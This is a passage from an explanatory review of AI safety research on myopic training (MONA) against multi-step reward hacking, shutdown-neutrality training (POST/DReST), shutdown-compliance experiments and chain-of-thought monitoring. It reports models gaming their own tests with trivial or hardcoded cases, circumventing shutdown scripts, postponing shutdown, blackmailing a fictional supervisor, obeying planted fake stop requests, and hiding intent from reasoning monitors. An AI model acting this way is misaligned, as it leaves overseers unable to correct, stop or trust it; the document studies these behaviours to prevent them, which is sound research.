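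The robot at the locked gate in the earlier example earns a total of 6 points if it waits, after losing 1 point a minute, or 2 points if it dumps the parcel. Now it can also spend a minute turning a camera to the wall and then falsely scan three parcels for 10 points each.

| Action | Reward now | Reward later | Approval | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the gate | −1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
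| Dump the parcel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn the camera | −1 | 30 | 0 | 29 | −1 |

Ordinary training favours turning the camera. Training on the immediate reward alone would favour dumping the parcel, but adding the supervisor's approval makes waiting the best choice even with a one-step horizon. The supervisor can withhold approval from turning the camera because it doesn't look useful for delivering a parcel, without having to work out what the robot could do once the camera faces the wall.

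### Why preparing an exploit no longer pays

Farquhar and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 3.1. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. They then use a criterion that Everitt and others proved in 2021. Under this criterion, an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its objective counts.

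In ordinary training, turning the camera affects all the later states and, through them, the points for the false scans, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, the objective for this action counts only its immediate reward and its approval, neither of which depends on any state after the one the action produces. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only that state and the two rewards that depend on it.

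Approval is one of those two rewards, so the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better to the supervisor than it is. The theorem also describes only what the objective rewards, so a trained network might still turn the camera out of habit, or because that action looks useful for some other reason. And the result holds only if approval doesn't depend on what happens later, which is a demanding condition.

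### Writing tests and then the code

The team's main test with a language model used programming problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, read a written description of a problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote the code, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed. This setup represents a future in which people rely on an AI system to help measure its own work.

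A separate copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1, with instructions to check that they were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. This rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code, and the code lost 0.002 points per character. The team trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with reference tests to measure how good the code really was. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

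Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the code earned later, while MONA did not. The rating of the tests served as the approval.

Suppose varied tests get a rating of 0.9 and the model's code passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. Leaving aside the length penalty, the reward in ordinary training is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.79 for the varied tests and 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.08 for the trivial ones, so training favours the trivial tests. In the test-writing step, MONA uses only the rating term, which is 0.09 for the varied tests and 0.08 for the trivial ones, so it favours the varied tests.

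Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and plotted the results over 1,500 training steps. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code was worse and did badly on the reference tests.

Examples from the runs show how this came about. At first, the code had obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters.

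After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The length penalty slightly favored the exploit, since returning the list unsorted saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code returned a fixed value that matched its one test.

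This explanation is incomplete, because a trivial test can be correct, and a rater that checked only correctness would give it full marks. In *43*, an interview with the co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) asks why the model trained with MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, the easiest kind. Lindner thinks the rater probably favoured more thorough tests even though nobody had told it to. If the rater had scored both kinds equally, MONA would have neither pushed the model away from its initial behaviour nor reinforced that behaviour. The team didn't run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone.

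Both methods used the same rater, so the comparison still shows that passing the later reward back to the first step caused the exploit. But it also shows that MONA's success depends on the supervisor rating the first step of an exploit at least slightly below an honest step, or on the model not tending to try the exploit.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes

Designers can reward only the final result of a task, or they can reward each step. Rewarding each step, often called process supervision, gives the agent more frequent feedback. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper about reward hacking by research agents, notes that process supervision may also be harder to exploit, though a model may learn to game whatever monitors its intermediate steps.

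The coding experiment shows that an agent rewarded for each step can still learn to prepare an exploit. The ordinary agent received one reward for its tests and another for its code, but training still maximised the sum. This encourages an agent to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score. MONA combines step rewards with a short horizon, and in this experiment the short horizon prevented the exploit. According to Lindner, some people once used "process supervision" to mean both, but the term now usually means only the rewards.

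Standard training of chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, since it usually optimises one response at a time. MONA would differ more from standard training for an agent that works on a research task for a day. Lindner suggests that a supervisor could let the agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach was good, instead of scoring the result at the end of the day.

### Longer horizons and noisy approval in a small grid

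The coding task had only two steps, so the team used a toy grid to study longer exploits. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, because the designers want only one box there. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution took 10 steps and the exploit took 20, the agent would earn 0.90 points for the honest solution and 1.80 for the exploit.

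To calculate approval, the team first trained a policy that always pushes in just one box. The approval for a step was this honest policy's expected reward afterwards. Blocking the camera brings the honest policy no closer to finishing, so that step earns no extra approval.

With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the exploit took fewer steps. With a long enough horizon, it always did so.

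The team then added random errors to the approval. With very noisy approval, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed to push in any box, and it needed a longer horizon to make up for the supervisor's mistakes. This narrowed the range of good horizons, because the noise hardly changed the horizon at which the exploit appeared. Lindner puts the range at roughly 5 to 15 steps and was surprised that noise did so little harm. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but it avoided the exploit better than with the noisiest approval.

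In another version of the grid, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning the exploit. This is reassuring about complicated exploits, but designers of a real agent won't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

Random errors are also a mild test. A supervisor who consistently approves of the first steps of an exploit would do much more damage than one who makes random errors, and Lindner agrees that such systematic biases could be a bigger problem.

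The result also held for neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the team's published data to calculate how their networks behaved at the end of training. The ordinary agent used the exploit 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never used the exploit and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

To test whether MONA worked only by making the network less likely to find the exploit, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a network that already used the exploit every time. The network unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, at least when the approval is exact.

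A shorter horizon is not always safer, though. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. As Lindner recalls it, one gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. Similarly, the first steps of a long exploit may happen to bring high reward in the short term, so that an agent with a short horizon starts it by accident. The team thinks an agent is much less likely to find an exploit this way than by optimising for it, but offers no guarantee.

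### Approval that depends on outcomes

A supervisor who checks what a step leads to before approving it can undo the effect of MONA. Suppose the delivery robot turns the camera, and the supervisor lets it finish its round, sees 30 extra points and bases the approval on them. In the table above, the approval for turning the camera rises from 0 to 30, and MONA then favours the same action as ordinary training. In terms of Theorem 3.1, a chain of arrows again runs from the action, through later states, to a reward that counts.

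Letting someone other than the agent finish the task doesn't fully solve this, because the agent can learn to steer whoever takes over. In an experiment on loan applications, MONA prevented the multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced, but the hacking returned when the team based approval on the decisions a fixed model later made.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the supervisor judges whether a step would help if the supervisor had to finish the task personally. This rules out plans that the supervisor could recognise as good but not carry out. The team expects that it will often be better for the supervisor to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued, without watching it do so. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, and observing the real outcome amounts to ordinary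 training.

A prediction market, in which people bet on the result, falls between these. Some traders may notice that turning the camera leads to a high score and bet accordingly, without telling the supervisor why. The supervisor would then approve the first step of an exploit without understanding it.

Filan points out that the danger comes from a supervisor who foresees the high score a step will lead to but not the trick behind it. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the score, or who foresees both, won't approve the step. Lindner thinks this dangerous combination is uncommon when a person imagines the consequences of a step, but it seems more common when an agent delegates work. For example, a manager may approve of hiring a contractor who reliably meets targets without being able to foresee how the contractor will meet them.

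Richard Ngo had raised a related objection in 2020. If supervisors reward what they imagine will turn out well, an agent can in principle earn the most approval by planning far ahead to mislead them about how things will turn out. Lindner accepts that such a policy would score well under MONA, but replies that training is unlikely to find it, because training improves the policy in small steps and the early stages of such a plan would usually look odd. This is plausible for an agent that begins without such a plan, but less reassuring for one that already has it.

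In practice, the supervisor may be another model that has learned what to approve. Heath tested this in the grid by training one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict the exploit, and using the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to exploit it, so the lack of reward hacking is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

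### What MONA costs

Agents trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. This helped in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was wrong, but when the reward is right, the agent misses good strategies that no supervisor would have approved.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. The reward in Go depends only on winning, so ordinary training could safely discover a move nobody understood. A supervisor judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

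Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example. Lee took the move seriously and thought about it for a long time, and commentators began to see its point after it was played. Some new openings found by Go programs would be harder to approve, but Filan thinks that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, is often enough to understand them. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. This would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA much better than arguing about one move.

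The team proves that MONA can improve on its supervisor. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. If the approval comes from the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. But when the measured reward is flawed, the "best possible" policy is the one that exploits it, so this approval would teach the exploit. Designers need approval that is good enough to guide the agent but doesn't simply predict the flawed score.

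Single-step exploits also remain. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed its own tests and returned the expected answer to each. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA did not. Designers can shorten the steps to make such exploits easier to spot, but this means asking for approval more often. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. That length would be hard to establish for a very capable agent.

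In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised improving monitoring first. They thought designers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it caused serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. The case for MONA has probably become stronger since. The behavior of the OpenAI agents that METR found pursuing a better test score in July 2026 was much closer to multi-step reward hacking, although this doesn't show that long-horizon training caused it.

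It is also unclear how often long horizons produce exploits. The team built another environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this and earned more when they did, but then went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The team attributes this to problems with the training set-up. Lindner says the coding task does not reflect how anyone would really build a coding agent, and would most like to see MONA tested on realistic tasks.

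Readers of the team's blog post proposed several variants. In one, a trusted but weaker model makes the decisions, and a stronger model earns reward for giving advice that the weaker one approves of. Someone replied that if designers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept whatever advice works and would no longer restrain the stronger model. Another suggestion was to let the supervisor of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes while revealing little about how a long exploit would turn out. The core team has since moved on to other work.

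### Short-sighted training and world models

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern the next state. That result doesn't cover MONA agents, because MONA limits which rewards count in training, not which goals the agent can pursue. A MONA agent can reach distant goals because the supervisor's approval guides it there one step at a time.

If MONA produced an agent that could reach a wide enough range of such goals, the main theorem of Richens and colleagues would apply to it too. A language model may also have learned much about the consequences of actions before MONA training begins. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained only to predict the next piece of text can still write coherent paragraphs, so training on a short horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

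A delivery robot trained with MONA could therefore predict exactly what would happen if it turned the camera to the wall, but its training would not have rewarded it for using that knowledge. The knowledge matters if the robot picks up a goal in some other way, such as through goal misgeneralisation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that an agent might then reason about its goal and take a single step that commits its later self to pursuing it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but might not prevent it.

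## Training agents not to care when they are shut down

MONA is meant to stop training from rewarding long exploits, but an agent may still pick up a goal that nobody intended. Its operators then need to be able to switch it off. The parcel robot described earlier had a reason to keep the operator away from its stop button, because it couldn't deliver parcels once stopped. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that pursues its goals well but doesn't resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to solve it by training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down.

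### Why so many goals favour staying on

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument that Turner and colleagues made in 2021. An agent first chooses between a room on the left, a room on the right, and permanent shutdown. Only the rooms lead to further choices. Suppose there are four possible end states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the one the agent's goal ranks highest. Shutdown is then best for only a quarter of goals, and that share falls as the rooms lead to more end states. Most goals therefore give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but the argument doesn't show how far the agent would go to avoid it.

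However, training does not pick goals at random from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit the training. A goal fits if the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible for that goal. In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to states it never met in training. Because those states played no part in training, swapping the rewards that a fitting goal assigns to any two of them produces another goal that fits.

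Suppose a robot's goal gives 5 points for shutting down, which it can do only once, and 1 point for every minute at a charging station. If each minute of delay reduces the value of a point by a quarter, staying at the station forever is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … = 4 points, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the rewards, the station is worth 20 points and shutdown 1, so the robot stays on. With three such stations, every goal that favours shutdown has at least three counterparts that don't. In general, with n states that the agent can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

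The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, because shutting down would be attractive to an agent that lost points for every minute of operation.

The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026) objects that agents generalise from what they have learned. For example, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone without ever having seen one. Brown and Young's maze agents support this objection, since their choices between new objects followed from the features of the objects they had trained on. The theorem is better read as a warning that training without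 any experience of shutdown may do little to make an agent accept it.

### A losing trade and how to avoid it

In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence their own stop button. As Thorstad explains it, such an agent can leave the button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The theorem applies to agents that have transitive preferences, plan ahead, and do not mind tampering with the button as such. An agent like this will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

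An agent with no preference between the two options would escape this result. Exact indifference is too fragile, because any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. Leaving the options unranked is more robust, but it makes the agent's preferences incomplete. According to a well-known argument, rational agents must have complete and transitive preferences, because agents without them can be led through trades that leave them worse off.

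The argument is simplest for preferences that run in a circle. The earlier robot with a circular ranking of medicine, flowers and letters would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the parcel it started with and less money. For gaps, take the robot that prefers medicine at noon to medicine at one o'clock, but has no preference between either of these and flowers at noon:

1. The robot is due to deliver the medicine at noon. The dispatcher offers it the flowers instead, and it may accept because it has no preference between the two.
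2. The dispatcher then offers it the medicine at one o'clock in place of the flowers. It may accept again, for the same reason.

The robot now has the later medicine delivery, which it ranks below the one it gave up, although neither swap went against its preferences.

Thornley replied in 2023 that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. In the first swap, the robot turned down medicine at noon, so it refuses to trade the flowers for medicine at one. To follow this rule, the robot must remember what it has turned down or plan both trades in advance. After the first swap, it also acts as if it ranked the flowers above medicine at one, so its choices may look more complete as its history grows. But the reply still seems to work against the argument, because the robot avoids the loss without filling the gap in its ranking.

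### Preferences only between histories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does until it is shut down. A robot with such preferences would rather deliver 20 parcels than 10 before a shutdown at noon. But it would have no preference between either of these and delivering 40 parcels before a shutdown at six.

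"Preference" again describes only behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose each. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue that such an agent need not also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. They point out that agents in the real world never directly choose how long they run before shutdown, because every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. They argue that a POST agent in this situation will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one running time more likely than another.

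The proof assumes that an agent without a preference between two options won't sacrifice anything to shift probability from one to the other. The paper compares an agent that violates this assumption to someone who freely decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. The assumption is already close to the conclusion, so the argument depends heavily on whether capable agents behave this way.

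Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a more exact condition, under which the agent ignores how likely each length is. It chooses option X over option Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's shutdown comes at time l, and the sum covers every possible l. Suppose the robot can spend some of its time blocking the operator's path:

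| | Parcels if shutdown is at noon | Parcels if shutdown is at six | Chance of lasting until six | Expected parcels | Sum without the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the path clear | 10 | 40 | 10% | 13 | 50 |
| Block the path | 8 | 37 | 90% | 34.1 | 45 |

An ordinary agent that maximises expected deliveries blocks the path, but the neutral agent leaves it clear because blocking it would mean delivering fewer parcels, no matter when the shutdown comes.

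This protection works only if resisting shutdown would make the agent do worse at its task. If the robot's quickest route ran through the cable of its stop button, cutting the cable would gain it parcels at either length, and neutrality would not stop the robot from doing so. In a comment beneath the forum version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal accepts that a POST agent would also create other agents if this helped at every length. The defender adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not accept doing worse at its task to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

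### A reward that shrinks with repetition

To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues invented a reward called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent moves around a small grid, collecting coins until its time runs out. Pressing a button somewhere in the grid gives it more time. It plays the same grid many times without any memory of earlier runs. In run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

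λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the length it chooses now. k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length.

In one of the grids that Cullen and colleagues used, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. Both give c/m = 1, so the larger coin earns no extra reward for the longer run. With λ = 0.9, two runs could go as follows:

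| First run | Second run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long, coin worth 4 | Long, coin worth 4 | 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 |
| Long, coin worth 4 | Short, coin worth 2 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 |
| Long, coin worth 4 | Long, coin worth 2 | 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 |

The agent would earn the most by alternating between lengths, but it can't tell which run it is in. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability and collect the best coin available at that length, which earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward always has this form.

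They score agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

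### Results in grids

In their main test, Thornley and colleagues used a single grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins collected. The DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents scored 0.199 and 0.936. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each run trained both properties at once.

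The formula requires the designers to know m, which would be hard to calculate for a real task. The team therefore left m out, kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough. But a score of 0.5 corresponds to an 89–11 split, which is far from even.

Each of these agents learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 grids that were not variants of any training grid.

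| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful on new test grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. If so, other ways of adding randomness might help ordinary agents just as much. The DReST agents were also no slower to train, overtaking the ordinary agents on the test grids within the first tenth of training.

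### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues then described such choices in words and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, to pick from five options. On 1,000 new prompts, it always chose the best option for the run length it picked, and it picked the longer run about 44 per cent of the time. It took much longer to become fully useful than a model trained with the ordinary reward. In a separate test, the models could gain more time by influencing a human overseer. The DReST model did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the ordinary model. The DReST result is ambiguous, because a model that had only learned to choose at random between short and long runs, with equal odds, would also score about 50 per cent.

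The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test. It offered two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, gambles in which they could make a late shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as blocking the path does for the robot. DReST training roughly halved the average probability that a model would choose to influence its shutdown. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Both final figures are well below one half, so the models had learned more than to choose at random.

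However, a fully neutral agent would never take that option. An agent that took it with probability 0.30 on each of ten separate occasions would influence its shutdown at least once 97 per cent of the time. When influencing shutdown was better at every length, Qwen favoured it, as the theory predicts, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned to avoid options that delay shutdown. That would be safe in these prompts, but it isn't neutrality. All these tests offered written options, and none involved an agent doing real work.

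### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance for the sake of safety. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. In the grid that Thornley and colleagues used, the ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents took that coin half the time and the coin worth 2 otherwise, so they averaged about 2.5, or 17 per cent less. Thorstad points out that the loss in coin value grows without limit as the coin behind the button becomes more valuable. However, the proportional loss can't exceed 50 per cent, because an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths still averages at least half of what the best agent collects.

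Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They reply that an agent in the real world would work as well as it could while treating the chance of shutdown as fixed, rather than choosing at random between finishing a job and stopping. A person who could do nothing about the risk of dying might act the same way. This seems a good reply for most tasks, but they have not yet tested it. It also depends on what counts as a shutdown. If designers counted a flat battery as one, a neutral robot would not spend ten minutes recharging to work for another day.

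Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent with imperfect goals might still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after they had told it to stop.

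Thornley and colleagues intend POST as a second line of defence for agents whose goals have gone wrong. For example, if a robot's only goal is to scan parcels as delivered, a request to stop is no evidence that stopping would serve that goal. They also think POST should be easier to instil than good goals, because the rule is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe. If POST were just as hard to instil, it would fail in the same cases as attempts to instil good goals. They plan to compare POST with alternatives but have not yet done so.

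### How current agents respond to a request to stop

Thorstad recounts an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction overrode all others.

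Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested many more situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked a model to respond as the agent. The recordings came from software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. They counted postponing, refusing or continuing to work as non-compliance.

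The team tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the software repairs, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In another test, they planted false requests in files and data that the agent read during its task, and the correct response was to keep working.

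| | Software repairs, with check | Software repairs, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
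| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored genuine shutdown requests but rarely obeyed fake ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a high compliance rate is not always a good sign.

### Survival, persistence or confusion

An agent may keep working after a shutdown request because it prefers to stay on, because it is pursuing its task, or because it misunderstood or mistrusted the request. Confusion and mistrust explain a good deal of the non-compliance. On the command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. In the developers' sessions, agents agreed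 to stop in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses but chose the "postpone" action, apparently because they misunderstood the available actions.

But some agents understood the request and carried on working. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown, saying that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, Kimi was told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop at once, but it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, and about half of the non-compliant responses in the software repairs included no reason.

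The difference in compliance between requests is better evidence that the agents were trying to finish their task. Neither "Stop now, please" nor a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task mentioned ending the agent. In the developers' sessions, agents failed to comply with the plain request 2.7 per cent of the time and with the cancellation 0.3 per cent of the time. An agent trying to finish its task has little reason to continue once nobody wants the result, whereas a preference for staying on would apply equally in both cases. DeepSeek's non-compliance in the software repairs also rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of the recordings to 6.1 per cent near the end, when stopping would have wasted the most work.

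An experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, which Thorstad also describes, is more direct evidence against the idea that models resist shutdown because they want to survive. They gave three leading models a version of the mathematics test. The models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped when they were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made an agent trying to survive resist more.

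These tests can't rule out such a preference in other situations. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. In an Anthropic experiment from 2025, Claude 4 tried to prevent a shutdown by blackmailing the fictional supervisor who planned it. The agents in the recordings were also given no goal beyond the task, so the recordings show little about agents that acquired their own goals in training.

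Persistence at a task can be dangerous even without any wish to survive. Thornley's proposal targets this motive too, but DReST training might not improve the ShutdownMod results. An agent in those tests can ignore the request without giving anything up, and neutrality only rules out giving something up to delay a shutdown. When the Qwen model trained with DReST could influence shutdown without giving anything up, it was close to indifferent. A neutral agent might therefore leave its stop button alone but still not stop when asked, so its operators would need a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

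## Training for reasoning ability and whether the reasoning stays readable

Operators who can reliably switch an agent off still need to know when to do it. With a language model, the first sign of trouble is often in the chain of thought, where the model may write what it is going to do before doing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the chain of thought of o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, for reward hacking. They found that reading the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

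### Why written reasoning is informative

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recalls that ten years ago researchers expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would leave people to judge their goals, beliefs and plans only from behaviour. The Sokoban network reasoned this way, and researchers needed probes to find its plan. Language models, however, do part of their reasoning in text that anyone can read.

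Models write out their reasoning because hard tasks require it. A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next one. It can go further only by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the text contains part of the actual calculation.

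This argument applies only to reasoning that a model must write out. A language model that dispatches delivery robots would have to write a lot to plan a route around three closed bridges, but it could decide to skip a difficult customer without writing anything about it.

Training also has to avoid pressuring the model to make its reasoning look good. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning text, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. OpenAI has kept this text from users since its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from such pressure. When Baker and colleagues penalised signs of reward hacking in the chain of thought, the models learned to hide their intent and went on hacking. The same could happen under a method like MONA if the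 supervisor's approval depended on the reasoning as well as the step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed even without such pressure.

### How researchers score monitorability

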